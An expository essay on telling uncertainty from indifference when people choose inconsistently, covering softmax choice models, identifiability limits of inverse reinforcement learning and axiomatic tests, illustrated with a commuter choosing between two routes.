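# Inferring preferences from inconsistent choices: uncertainty about the best option or indifference among the options

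## What inconsistent choices are, and what could explain them

Experiments in economics and psychology have repeatedly found that people often choose differently when they face the same options twice. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, note that this happens even when very little time separates the two choices. Economists call this inconsistent or stochastic choice. It complicates inferring people's preferences from their behaviour, because if we assume that a person prefers whatever she chooses, her two choices imply opposite preferences. The problem affects economists who forecast the effect of a new road toll and engineers who train AI systems on human behaviour.

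A commuter drives to the same office every morning. She takes route A on seven days in ten and route B on the other three. The hour, the weather and her appointments look the same on A days and B days to an observer who can't read her thoughts.

The two most obvious explanations are uncertainty and indifference. She may not know which route suits her better, so she sometimes takes one and sometimes the other, but would be glad to find out. Or she may find the two routes equally good, so she has nothing to find out and does not care which she takes.

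The difference matters to anyone who wants to help her. Suppose a navigation assistant has live traffic data and a month of her trips. If she doesn't know which route is better, the assistant should tell her, or she may get stuck in traffic. If she finds them equally good, it should pick either one without messaging her, because a message would distract her without improving her choice. The assistant has no obvious way to tell from the seven-to-three split which explanation is right.

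### Preference, utility and belief

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) uses "preference" to mean a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a person ranks one thing above another. To be indifferent is to value the two equally. Both are evaluations, whereas the commuter's turn at the junction is an action that depends on her beliefs as well as her preferences. She may prefer the shorter drive and still take the longer one because she mistakenly thinks it is shorter.

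The economist Paul Samuelson rejected this separation in 1938, proposing to define preferences by choices and drop the mental states altogether. Some economists still hold that preferences merely summarise patterns of choice. If they are right, whether the commuter is unsure or indifferent depends only on what she would do in other circumstances. The main reply, given in the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, is that many choices, such as what to study at university, depend on what a person expects to follow from them. This seems true of the commuter too, since a traffic report could change her route without changing what she wants. Functionalists take a position in between. They identify preferences by their role in producing behaviour, so they can ask what a machine prefers without first settling whether it has a mind.

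Utility puts numbers on preferences. A utility function gives each outcome a number, so that a person prefers the outcome with the higher number and is indifferent between outcomes with the same number. Belief gets numbers as well: a probability between 0 and 1 for each state the world might be in. Expected utility combines the two. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), slightly simplified, the expected utility of taking route A is

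EU(A) = Σ p(s) × u(A, s),

where the sum runs over the possible states s, p(s) is her probability for each, and u(A, s) is the utility of what happens if she takes A in that state. Expected utility theory, the prevailing account of rational choice, tells her to take the option for which this number is highest.

### Working back from choices

Machine learning researchers have their own terms for decisions made in sequence. A reward function gives a number to each action in each situation, much as utility does. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation; at the junction, the commuter's policy is A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and finds, by trial and error, a policy that earns a lot of reward. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the observer starts from a person's actions and looks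 for the reward function that the person was pursuing.

Route choice is one of the biggest uses of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a study of 110 million Google Maps trips, to their knowledge the largest published application of IRL. The study estimated how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery against one another, and the resulting recommendations raised a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

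Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* that a model can reproduce the paths people took without recovering their preferences, because a flexible reward function also captures other influences on the recorded trips, such as missing alternatives, congestion and errors in the location data. If roadworks close route A on three mornings in ten, a careless observer will conclude that the commuter has a moderate liking for route B. IRL also normally assumes that the person acts more or less optimally, which Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, call a big limitation when people are still learning how to act well.

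"More or less" has to carry some weight here, because a perfect maximiser would not behave like the commuter at all. As Rawat and Rust point out, one action is almost always strictly best in the standard model, so that anyone who always takes the best action takes the same one every time, exact ties aside. Observers therefore need a rule that lets choices vary. The usual one is the softmax choice rule, also called logit or Boltzmann rationality. For two routes it reads

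P(A) = exp(β × EU(A)) / [exp(β × EU(A)) + exp(β × EU(B))],

and each further option adds one more term of the same form to the denominator. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use this rule with expected utilities in it, as here; other researchers put in utilities or rewards.

The parameter β measures how consistently the commuter chooses the better route. At β = 0 she takes each route half the time, however much better route A is. As β grows she takes the better route more often, and in the limit she always takes it. With two options, her choice probabilities depend only on the product of β and the difference in value, so taking route A seven days in ten fits a large difference with a small β as well as a small difference with a large β.

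β measures how far she departs from always taking the better route, but not why. Rawat and Rust show that the same formula results whether she decides perfectly each morning based on something the observer cannot see or likes mixing her choices for its own sake.

### Equal outcomes and balanced ignorance

Decision theorists use the word "indifferent" for two conditions that the assistant has to distinguish. A person is indifferent between two outcomes when they have the same utility for her. She is indifferent between two acts when they have the same expected utility, even if their outcomes can differ enormously.

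Suppose the commuter cares only about time and loses one unit of utility for each minute in the car. In the first case, each route always takes forty minutes. In the second case, a freight train blocks one of the two routes every morning. Each route is equally likely to be blocked, and she cannot tell which one it is before she sets out. The clear route takes thirty minutes and the blocked route fifty.

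| | Train on route A | Train on route B | Average, either route | Minutes a traffic report saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal outcomes | A 40, B 40 | A 40, B 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Balanced ignorance | A 50, B 30 | A 30, B 50 | 40 | 10 |

Both routes have an expected utility of −40 in both cases. Without further information, either route is a rational choice under expected utility theory, and an observer who knew only her expected utilities could not tell the cases apart. The cases differ in the value of a traffic report, which would be useless to her in the first case but would save her an average of ten minutes a trip in the second, or about 33 hours over 200 working days.

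The general definitions follow the same pattern. She is indifferent between the outcomes if u(A, s) = u(B, s) in every state s that she thinks possible. She is in balanced ignorance if EU(A) = EU(B) although u(A, s) and u(B, s) differ in at least one of those states. Since the averages are equal, an advantage for A in one state has to come with an advantage for B in another, and so she always gains by learning the state before she chooses. The gain from learning it for certain is half the average size of the gap:

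½ × Σ p(s) × |u(A, s) − u(B, s)|.

With a gap of twenty minutes in each state, that is ten minutes. This quantity is the value of perfect information, and it is zero exactly when the outcomes are equally good in every state she thinks possible.

Equally good outcomes can be different. Route A could be quick and ugly and route B slow and pretty, with the scenery exactly making up for the extra minutes. Adding a small bonus to one route doesn't distinguish indifference from uncertainty about which route is better. If the assistant could take one minute off route A in every state, an expected-utility maximiser would choose A every day in either case.

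The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rational choice describes an example from Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin that closely resembles the freight train example. A woman may bet on three tennis matches. She knows the players in the first match well and knows that they are very evenly matched. She knows nothing about the players in the second. In the third, she knows that one player is much better than the other, but not which one. Her evidence favors neither player in any match, so presumably she should give each player an even chance in all three. Yet it seems reasonable for her to bet only on the first.

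Some theorists conclude that a single probability does not fully describe what she believes, and replace it with an interval or a set of probabilities. Whether or not they are right, equal odds do not show how much there is to learn. A friend who follows tennis could tell her almost nothing useful about the first match, but could tell her almost for certain who will win the third. How much there is to learn is also what the assistant needs to determine about the commuter.

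Evenly balanced uncertainty is also unusual, because the evidence usually leans one way. If the commuter always thinks route A is more likely to be clear, and she maximises expected utility, she will take A every day despite her uncertainty. For her choices to vary, something else must vary from morning to morning, such as a private signal. For example, a glimpse of the level crossing from her kitchen window might favour A on seven days in ten. Indifference, by contrast, is compatible with any split, so it gives no reason to expect seven to three. Under the softmax rule, however, an exact tie in expected utility produces an even split, so seven to three would imply that A has at least slightly higher expected utility.

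### Rival explanations

Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, list six explanations that researchers commonly give for inconsistent choices, among them limited attention and the cost of acquiring information. The second of these is itself a kind of uncertainty, in which the commuter could find out which route is better but does not think it worth the trouble. Six others would have to go before an observer could settle on either uncertainty or indifference:

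- Indecisiveness: she ranks neither route above the other and does not hold them equal either, so that even a slightly improved route A might fail to win her over.
- Slips: she prefers A and meant to take it, but missed the turning.
- Changing tastes: she wants speed on some mornings and scenery on others, and chooses correctly each time.
- Experimentation: she thinks A is better and tries B now and then anyway.
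- Deliberate randomisation: she wants the mixture itself and would be less happy with either route every day.
- Systematic bias: on reflection she would rather take A, but B passes a bakery, and three mornings in ten she gives in.

These other explanations overlap with one another and with the two main ones. Someone who is certain about both routes learns nothing by trying the worse one, so experimentation usually involves some uncertainty. Uncertainty is harder to separate from indecisiveness. Ok and Tserenjigmid count a person as indecisive when she cannot compare the options for any of several reasons, including a lack of information about them or about her own tastes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences distinguishes incomplete preferences that more knowledge or reflection would complete in exactly one way from those that could be completed in several ways, or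 in none. The first kind is the same as uncertainty about the best option and calls for the same help from the assistant. In the other two kinds, a person might know every fact about both routes and still be unable to rank them. Philosophers called epistemicists deny that such cases exist. They hold that one option is always better or the two are equal, even when nobody can discover which.

Bias is a greater concern than slips, because slips tend to average out over many observations and bias does not. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. An observer who attributes every departure from the best choice to random noise will predict this person's behaviour very well but conclude that they want to smoke.

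### Davidson and Marschak's warning

In *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (1958, published as a book chapter in 1959), the philosopher Donald Davidson and the economist Jacob Marschak list five ways to reconcile inconsistent choices with theories that assume fixed preferences. One is to treat the inconsistency as the chooser's error. Another is to argue that the options were never really the same (a dollar now and a dollar in ten minutes might count as two different things). The third is to read every inconsistency as indifference. On this reading, someone who picks a over b and soon afterwards b over a is indifferent between them, and someone who picks a over b, b over c and c over a is indifferent among all three. Davidson and Marschak add that in practice this "would probably make indifference all-pervasive".

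The other two ways use probabilities. In an earlier experiment, Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee had counted a person as indifferent when she chose each option half the time. Davidson and Marschak went further and built choice probabilities into the axioms of the theory. They define a person as "stochastically preferring" A to B when she chooses A with a probability above one half and below one. If the commuter's true probability of choosing route A is 0.7, she prefers route A on this reading, but the same choices count as indifference on the third reading.

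The third reading, which treats reversals as indifference, can lead to an implausible conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences describes a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, starting with black coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the cup before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker who chooses between them repeatedly will presumably go back and forth. If each reversal shows indifference, and indifference carries over from one pair to the next, as is usually assumed, then the drinker must be indifferent between black coffee and coffee with 999 grains of sugar.

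Ok and Tserenjigmid make a similar point formally. They say that indifference can account for a pattern of choices if there is a complete ranking under which the options a person sometimes picks from each menu are exactly the best ones in that menu. If she picks every option in every menu at least occasionally, a ranking that ties all the options meets this condition. Indifference can therefore account for the choices of someone who takes x over y 99 times in 100, although it is far more natural to think that she prefers x and occasionally slips. The softmax rule gives every option some chance at any finite β, so an observer who watched a softmax chooser for long enough and read each reversal as indifference would conclude that she is indifferent among all the options.

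That is an argument against inferring indifference from single reversals, but it doesn't establish how much real indifference there is. Dohmen and Gerasimou, who quote the warning, found no systematic attempt to check it in the decades since. They think it is unclear how far the warning still applies once an observer fits strict preferences and indifferences to all of a person's choices together.

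## What choice frequencies alone can show

Suppose the assistant has watched the commuter for so many mornings that the seven-to-three split cannot be a fluke. She takes route A with probability 0.7 each day, whatever she did the day before. At least three accounts fit this pattern equally well, and in all of them a minute is still worth one unit of utility.

In the near-indifference account, route A is better by about 0.85 minutes, or 51 seconds, and she follows the softmax rule with β = 1. Under that rule, the odds that she chooses A over B are exp(β × the difference in value), so a difference of ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85 gives odds of seven to three.

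In the uncertainty account, route A is twenty minutes faster every day, but she doesn't know it. Each morning she gets a new private signal, such as a hunch from the radio news, that points to the faster route 70 percent of the time, and she follows it.

In the habit account, she knows that the two routes are equally good in every respect she cares about. She takes A more often only out of habit.

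| Account | Advantage of route A (minutes) | Why she sometimes takes B | Gain per trip from knowing the truth (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-indifference | 0.85 | Noise in her choice | 0.25 |
| Uncertainty | 20 | Her signal is wrong | 6 |
| Habit | 0 | Nothing is at stake | 0 |

The last column is the share of mornings on which she takes B multiplied by the time she loses by taking it, assuming that she always takes A once she knows the truth. Over 200 working days, the gains come to 51 minutes, 20 hours and nothing. A daily message that takes a minute of her attention is worth sending only if the uncertainty account is correct.

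Watching her for longer doesn't help the assistant tell the three accounts apart. All three give any particular record of n mornings, k of them on route A, the same probability, 0.7^k × 0.3^(n − k). The explanation is therefore not identifiable from choice frequencies, and the assistant will give the accounts the same odds after ten thousand mornings as it did at the start.

The uncertainty account depends on three strong assumptions about the commuter. The first is that she gets no feedback, although anyone with a clock would notice a twenty-minute difference within a week or two. This assumption is easier to believe of a pension fund, whose results come decades later. The second is that she doesn't pool her past signals. If the signals are independent and she followed the majority of them so far, she would pick the right route with a probability of 92 percent after 11 mornings and 97 percent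 after 21. Ignoring past signals would make sense if the better route changed from day to day, as with the freight train, because yesterday's signal would be useless today. The third is that she starts out fairly open-minded, because if she were more than 70 percent sure that A was faster by twenty minutes, a signal in favour of B would not change her mind.

### Why the softmax rule does not settle the matter

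An observer cannot identify the right account by fitting the usual model, the softmax rule. Softmax predicts an even split when two options are tied, so it cannot represent the habit account and would credit route A with an advantage that isn't there. It also cannot separate the other two accounts, because an advantage of twenty minutes with β = 0.042 fits as well as one of 0.85 minutes with β = 1. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, points out that no set of axioms determines β, so a claim about its right value is meaningless until something fixes the scale of the rewards.

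Even if the scale were fixed, we still wouldn't know what the noise is. It could consist of mistakes. Rawat and Rust describe an early method that treats it this way, Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL (2007), in which the demonstrator works out the value of each action as if she would act perfectly from then on, and then sometimes makes a mistake. The figure of 0.25 minutes in the table is based on this interpretation. But the same formula also follows from quite different explanations of the noise.

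The economist Daniel McFadden's version from the 1970s has no mistakes in it. On a given morning route A is worth v_A + ε_A to the commuter and route B is worth v_B + ε_B. She knows both of the ε terms, or taste shocks, which might reflect her mood or an errand, and she takes whichever route is worth more that day. The observer sees neither shock. She takes A whenever ε_B − ε_A is smaller than v_A − v_B. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a longer right tail) with scale σ, their difference follows a logistic distribution, and so

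P(A) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(v_A − v_B)/σ)].

This is the softmax rule with β = 1/σ. In 1987, John Rust extended the derivation to sequences of decisions, replacing v with an action value, Q, which is the immediate reward from an action plus the discounted value of what follows.

If this story is true, telling her to take A every day would do harm. With the average value of route B set to zero, choosing afresh each morning gives her ln(1 + 7/3), or about 1.20 minutes' worth per trip, whereas taking A every day would give her 0.85. The weak point of the story is the Gumbel distribution. In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, Matějka and McKay (2015) find no clear economic or psychological justification for it.

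Their own derivation starts from the cost of information. Before choosing, the commuter decides what to find out and how thoroughly. The cost is λ times the expected fall in her entropy, a standard measure of how much uncertainty a set of probabilities contains. She then takes the route that looks better. If she gathers information optimally, her choice probability for given true values v_A and v_B is

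P(A) = exp((v_A + α_A)/λ) / [exp((v_A + α_A)/λ) + exp((v_B + α_B)/λ)].

The weights α_A and α_B depend on her beliefs beforehand and on λ, but not on the true values. If the routes looked alike to her beforehand, the weights cancel and leave the plain softmax rule with β = 1/λ. If they did not look alike, the seven-to-three split shows only that

(v_A − v_B) + (α_A − α_B) = λ × ln(7/3).

Route A's lead could then come entirely from its reputation, and A could even be the slower route on the mornings in question. On this account, advice would help her. Suppose that λ = 1, that one route is better by 0.85 minutes and that she starts with even odds on which one it is. A free, accurate report is then worth about a third of a minute to her, with three quarters of that coming from better choices and the rest from the effort she saves.

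A taste for mixing gives the same formula again. Suppose that, besides the value of the drive, she gets a bonus of σ times the entropy of her own policy, which is highest when she is equally likely to take either route. With σ = 1 and the value of B at zero, she sets her probability p of taking A so as to maximise

0.85p − p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The derivative is zero where ln(p/(1 − p)) = 0.85, so p = 0.7 and the bonus is 0.61. Rawat and Rust show that this bonus equals the average taste shock on the routes that a shock-driven commuter picks, so the two explanations give the same totals as well as the same choice probabilities. They also doubt that people have a taste for entropy, since it is not clear why anyone should care about the entropy of their policy.

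In inverse reinforcement learning, the entropy need not describe the person. Brian Ziebart and colleagues' maximum-entropy method, a standard method in the field, considers every policy that matches the demonstrator's average trip on chosen features, such as minutes or miles of motorway. It then picks the one with the highest entropy, to avoid assumptions that the data don't require. The result is a softmax policy. Ziebart's group applied an early version to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80 percent of the routes held back for testing. This is good evidence that the method predicts routes, but it doesn't show whether the drivers were making mistakes, following their moods or saving themselves effort.

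Pitis begins with requirements on a rational agent instead of a process in its head. The central one, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that the ratio of the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference in their values and not on what else is available. Write ψ(d) for the ratio when the difference is d. With three actions, the ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c must equal the ratio of a to c, so

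ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂).

If better actions are always more likely to be chosen, the only solution is ψ(d) = exp(βd), which is the softmax rule. A related requirement ties an action's probability to how much value the menu would lose without it, and this implies the entropy bonus as well. Pitis interprets the bonus as the value of choosing for oneself rather than having an outside lottery choose with the same odds, and concedes that the theorem assumes this value without explaining it.

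The theorem does not apply to the commuter because she has only two routes. Two actions give only one ratio of choice probabilities, so any rule that makes A more likely as its advantage grows meets the consistency requirement. Her behaviour therefore does not favour softmax over, for example, a rule based on the normal distribution.

Pitis also lists ten earlier derivations and motivations for softmax, from fields including econometrics and online learning, and takes their convergence as evidence of the formula's importance. That seems right for designing an agent, but the convergence is a problem for inferring preferences, because the more processes produce softmax choices, the less we can learn from a good softmax fit about which process produced them.

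### What a policy fixes when the noise is softmax

Suppose the observer nevertheless knows that the noise is softmax and knows β. Write π(a|s) for the probability of action a in situation s. Taking logarithms of the softmax rule gives

ln[π(a|s) / π(b|s)] = β × [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)].

As Rawat and Rust explain, this identifies only the differences between action values. Adding ten units to the value of both routes changes no choice, so the limitation hardly matters for a single trip. It matters a good deal in a sequence of decisions, because Q combines the immediate reward, the person's beliefs about what will follow and the weight she gives to the future.

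Suppose the commuter can fill up at a petrol station on route A, which takes five minutes today and saves her ten next week. She seldom stops, perhaps because she cares little about next week, doubts that she will save any time, or can't stand the smell of petrol. Each reason lowers the value of stopping relative to driving on, and how often she stops shows only that relative value.

With ten situations and two actions in each, a policy consists of ten free probabilities. The unknowns are twenty rewards, 180 free probabilities in her beliefs about which situation follows which action, and a discount factor, which determines how much value a reward loses for each period she waits for it. Because there are far more unknowns than probabilities in the policy, no amount of data on the policy can recover all of them without further restrictions.

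Economists usually assume that her beliefs match the true probabilities, set the discount factor in advance and take the reward of one "anchor" action in each situation as given. They can then calculate all the other rewards from the policy. (An observer who already knows the rewards can sometimes infer the beliefs instead.) Rawat and Rust call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor yields wrong rewards while the model still fits the behaviour perfectly. A perfect fit is trivial to get. With β = 1, the observer can use the logarithm of each choice probability as its reward, which gives −0.36 for route A and −1.20 for route B. These rewards reproduce the seven-to-three split exactly because they are calculated from it.

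There is also a whole family of reward functions that imply the same behaviour. Take any function h that gives a number to each situation, and let γ be the discount factor. Replacing the reward r(s, a) with

r(s, a) + γ × Σ h(s′) p(s′|s, a) − h(s),

where the sum runs over the situations s′ that might come next, leaves the policy as it was. In effect the observer credits each action with a bonus for where it leads and takes the bonus back when she moves on. The trouble starts when the roads change. If a left turn that used to lead to the bridge now leads to a building site, the observer's reward function still credits the turn with the bonus for the bridge, and its predictions go wrong.

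Observing the same person in two environments can also help. Rawat and Rust report a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that this determines her rewards up to a constant, provided that actions lead to sufficiently different results in the two environments. For the commuter, these might be the road network before and after a new bridge opens. Even with one environment, some predictions about new circumstances are the same under every reward function that fits her choices.

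These results rely on exponential discounting, in which each extra period of waiting cuts a reward's value by the same fraction. A lot of evidence indicates that people instead discount hyperbolically, so that a delay matters more the sooner it comes. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that for people who discount in such ways, IRL generally cannot recover enough about the reward function to identify the correct optimal policy. An assistant therefore generally could not learn what would be best for such a person from her choices alone.

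### When most choices go to the worse option

So far the noise has been softmax. If the observer gives up that assumption, even the direction of the preference is in doubt.

Suppose route B is better for the commuter by half a minute. On seven mornings in ten she thinks A is better by one minute, an error of 1.5 minutes in A's favour. On the other three she thinks B is better by four minutes, an error of 3.5 minutes in B's favour. Her errors average zero, since 0.7 × 1.5 = 0.3 × 3.5. She takes A on seven days in ten, although she would do better to take B every day.

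The example works because the errors are skewed, with small, frequent errors in one direction and large, rare ones in the other. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) states the general result, which it describes as well known to specialists but rarely stated. If the noise can have any distribution with a mean of zero, choice frequencies reveal no preference between any two options. If the distribution is symmetric, the option that the person chooses more often also has the higher utility. The softmax rule assumes this symmetry for pairs of options, so an observer who uses it will never consider that the commuter's usual route might be the worse one.

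Skewed noise is plausible. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe a person choosing between a sure 1 and a one-in-twenty chance of 20. Her utility from an amount x is x to the power α, and her taste for risk varies, with α equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 1.4. She takes the sure payment whenever α is below 1, which is 60 percent of the time. Yet the gamble's utility is higher on average, by about 0.05, because its average advantage when α is above 1 is much larger than its average disadvantage when α is below 1.

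If a person's tastes really do vary, whether an observer should look for the average or for what she prefers most often depends on the decision the observer has to make. "She prefers the sure payment" could just mean that she prefers it most of the time, in which case the majority choice reveals her preference by definition. But an assistant that must buy the commuter a yearly toll pass for one route or the other should care about how much she gains or loses each day, and so about the average. If the noise consists of errors instead, the majority choice does not define her preference, since a route does not become better because she often misjudges it.

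Assumptions about noise have also determined which theory real data favoured. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a study by Buschena and Zilberman (2000) of choices among gambles. The data favoured rivals to expected utility theory when the noise was assumed to be the same size in every choice, but no rival did better than expected utility once the size could vary. Since nobody observes the noise in utility directly, choices alone could not show which assumption was correct. Data on how long people take to choose can sometimes make such assumptions unnecessary.

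### Whether simplicity can decide

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that an observer without a theory of the noise cannot infer preferences by taking the simplest explanation of the choices either.

Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all of her reasoning, biases and habits. A pair (p, R) explains her if p(R) is the policy she follows. Even an observer who knows her complete policy, covering every situation she could face, can't rule out any reward function, because for any R there is a planner that ignores it and produces her policy anyway. An assistant can't avoid the problem by acting cautiously. Whatever it does, under some reward function that fits her behaviour, it falls short of the best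 achievable reward by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

Most of these pairs are contrived, and one would expect a preference for simplicity to remove them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that explains the commuter yields her policy in one easy step, by applying p to R. So no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the policy, because a program can build them from it with a few extra instructions:

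- She cares about nothing, and her planner produces her actual driving whatever the rewards are.
- She wants only to drive exactly as she does, and does so perfectly.
- She wants only to avoid driving as she does, and fails every time.

The first of these extends the habit account to her whole life. An observer who strongly prefers simple explanations therefore leans towards concluding that she is totally indifferent, whether or not she is.

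Reversing the reward function causes a similar problem. If (p, R) explains the commuter's choices, so does a pair with the reward function −R and a planner that negates the reward function it is given and then plans as p does. The two minus signs cancel, and they add almost nothing to the length of the program. The explanation that she likes short drives and plans sensibly is therefore about as simple as the explanation that she likes long drives and always chooses wrongly.

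These steps have proofs, given a programming language in which the basic operations are short. The argument also requires the sensible explanation, the one people would accept on reflection, to be clearly more complex than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and they support this informally. A sensible explanation has to say how strong each bias is in each setting. For instance, it has to explain why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People from different cultures disagree about what counts as irrational, and the same person may change her mind. Centuries of work on human rationality have not produced a simple account of it.

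That support is weaker than it looks, because it shows only that the sensible explanation is complex. Her behaviour is complex too, and the explanation has to be compared with the shortest program that generates it. If that program consists of her actual values and reasoning, the absurd pairs must contain it plus a few extra instructions, so the sensible explanation is slightly simpler. The difference would depend on the choice of programming language, and observing more of her behaviour would never increase it, because all the pairs predict the same behaviour. So even if the conjecture is false, simplicity is a fragile basis for deciding what somebody wants.

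The proof that two environments are enough to determine a person's rewards assumes the softmax rule, which fixes the planner in advance. Here the planner is also unknown, so this result doesn't contradict that proof. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) places the impossibility results in this setting, where the observer learns the reward function and the model of behaviour together from a single stream of data.

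Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is no reason for despair, and the observer can respond to it in two ways. The first is to add assumptions about what people are likely to want or how badly they are likely to plan. People must already make similar assumptions, since they judge one another's aims and mistakes all the time and often agree. The second is to use a different kind of data, such as choices in tasks where the person's goal is known. The observer can learn from those choices how she plans, then apply the result where her goal is unknown. An early attempt, which led to *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), tried versions of both approaches. One version started from a planner close to softmax and adjusted it to fit a systematically irrational agent. Armstrong and Mindermann call the early attempt promising.

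Suppose the commuter takes route B whenever a sign announces an hour's delay on route A. An observer who makes the modest assumption that people usually avoid large, obvious losses can conclude that she dislikes delay, and can rule out that she cares about nothing or likes traffic jams. But the assumption does not distinguish between the three explanations of her choices on ordinary mornings, which are that the difference between the routes is small, that she cannot see it, and that there is none.

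## Choices across different menus

So far the assistant knows only that the commuter splits her trips seven to three between routes A and B. It can learn more when her options change, for example because a third route opens or roadworks add a detour. Each explanation of the split limits how her choices from different menus can relate, so some combinations of choices rule an explanation out.

Ok and Tserenjigmid work out these limits for indifference, indecisiveness and experimentation. Here, P(x, S) is the probability that she chooses option x from menu S. The notation x ≽ y means that x is at least as good as y by her own standards, and x ≻ y means that she strictly prefers x, so that x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not.

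### Testing for indifference

Random choice is "induced by indifference" if there is a complete and transitive ranking ≽ such that, for every menu S,

P(x, S) > 0 if and only if x ≽ y for every y in S.

A ranking is complete if it compares every pair of options, with ties allowed, and transitive if x ≽ y and y ≽ z imply x ≽ z. If a person has such a ranking, her choices from pairs reveal it. She strictly prefers x to y if she always chooses x, and is indifferent if she sometimes chooses each.

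To find out whether one exists, the observer can check two conditions. Together they hold exactly when indifference can account for the choices. (The β in the name of one of them has nothing to do with the softmax parameter.)

- Stochastic Chernoff axiom: if she sometimes picks an option from a large menu, she also sometimes picks it from any smaller menu that contains it. In symbols, if x ∈ S ⊆ T and P(x, T) > 0, then P(x, S) > 0.
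- Stochastic β-axiom: if she sometimes picks y from a menu that contains x, and sometimes takes x when only x and y are available, then she also sometimes picks x from that menu. In symbols, if x, y ∈ S, P(y, S) > 0 and P(x, {x, y}) > 0, then P(x, S) > 0.

Ok and Tserenjigmid illustrate the test with three patterns of choice among options x, y and z. The names in the table are only labels.

| Pattern | x or y | x or z | y or z | All three available |
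|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 50% x, 50% y | always x | always y | 50% x, 50% y |
| Lopsided split | 99% x, 1% y | always x | always y | 99% x, 1% y |
| Broken tie | 50% x, 50% y | 50% x, 50% z | always y | 50% x, 50% y |

We would expect the even split from somebody who likes x and y equally and z less, but indifference cannot explain the broken tie. Let x be route A, y route B, and z route B with a short detour around roadworks. The commuter sometimes chooses A over B and sometimes B over A. She also varies between A and the detour, but she never takes the detour when B is available. If she were indifferent in both cases, A would be as good as B and as good as the detour. By transitivity, B would then be no better than the detour, yet she always chooses B over it. Her choices also violate the β-axiom, because she sometimes picks the detour over A, but from the full menu she sometimes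 picks A and never the detour.

A lopsided split, such as the 99-in-100 case, passes because the test depends only on whether each probability is positive. Ok and Tserenjigmid therefore call passing it "necessary, but not sufficient". An observer can draw a definite conclusion from a failure but learns rather little from a pass.

Even a failure is hard to establish with real data, because the test depends on probabilities of exactly zero. If the commuter had a 1 percent chance of taking the detour over B each morning, there would be a 37 percent chance that an observer never saw her take it in a hundred mornings. The observer would then wrongly conclude that she always takes B.

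The test for experimentation uses more of the data. A person's choices are "compatible with experimentation" if some complete ranking of the options meets three conditions. First, the option she picks most often from any menu is among the best in that menu. Second, she never picks a worse option more often than a better one. Third, the ranking places x strictly above y if she picks x more often than y from every menu that contains both and from which she sometimes picks y.

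The lopsided split also passes this test, but x now ranks strictly above y instead of tying with it. Softmax choices pass both tests too. An observer who reads them as indifference would rank all the options as tied, while one who reads them as experimentation would rank the options by their softmax values. So the observer can't determine the explanation from these choices and has to settle on one before inferring a ranking.

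### Testing for indecisiveness

Someone who cannot compare two options may also waver between them. To allow for this, Ok and Tserenjigmid drop the requirement that the ranking be complete. Choices are "induced by lack of strict preference" if, for every menu S,

P(x, S) > 0 if and only if no y in S satisfies y ≻ x.

A weaker condition, the Stochastic Condorcet axiom, now replaces the β-axiom. Under this axiom, if she sometimes takes an option over every one of the options she picks from the menu, she must sometimes pick that option from the menu too. The broken tie meets this condition because she never takes the detour over plain route B.

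This still leaves the observer unable to tell indifference from indecisiveness, because neither involves a strict preference. Economists commonly believed that choices could only ever reveal complete preferences. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argued that an observer can separate the two by bringing in other options. If x and y are equally good, she should treat them alike in every other comparison. Their rule is that she is indifferent between x and y when, for every other option z,

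x ≻ z if and only if y ≻ z, and z ≻ x if and only if z ≻ y.

If some z breaks this pattern, she is indecisive. By this rule, the commuter is indecisive between A and B, because she strictly prefers B to the detour but does not strictly prefer A to it.

If the assistant has seen her choose only between A and B, it will classify her as indifferent by default, because there is no third option to break the pattern. Her choices also could never show that the rule is mistaken. According to *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016), an analysis of Eliaz and Ok's approach, requiring preferences to obey the rule puts no further restriction on choices. The rule is therefore partly a convention about when to use the word "indifferent".

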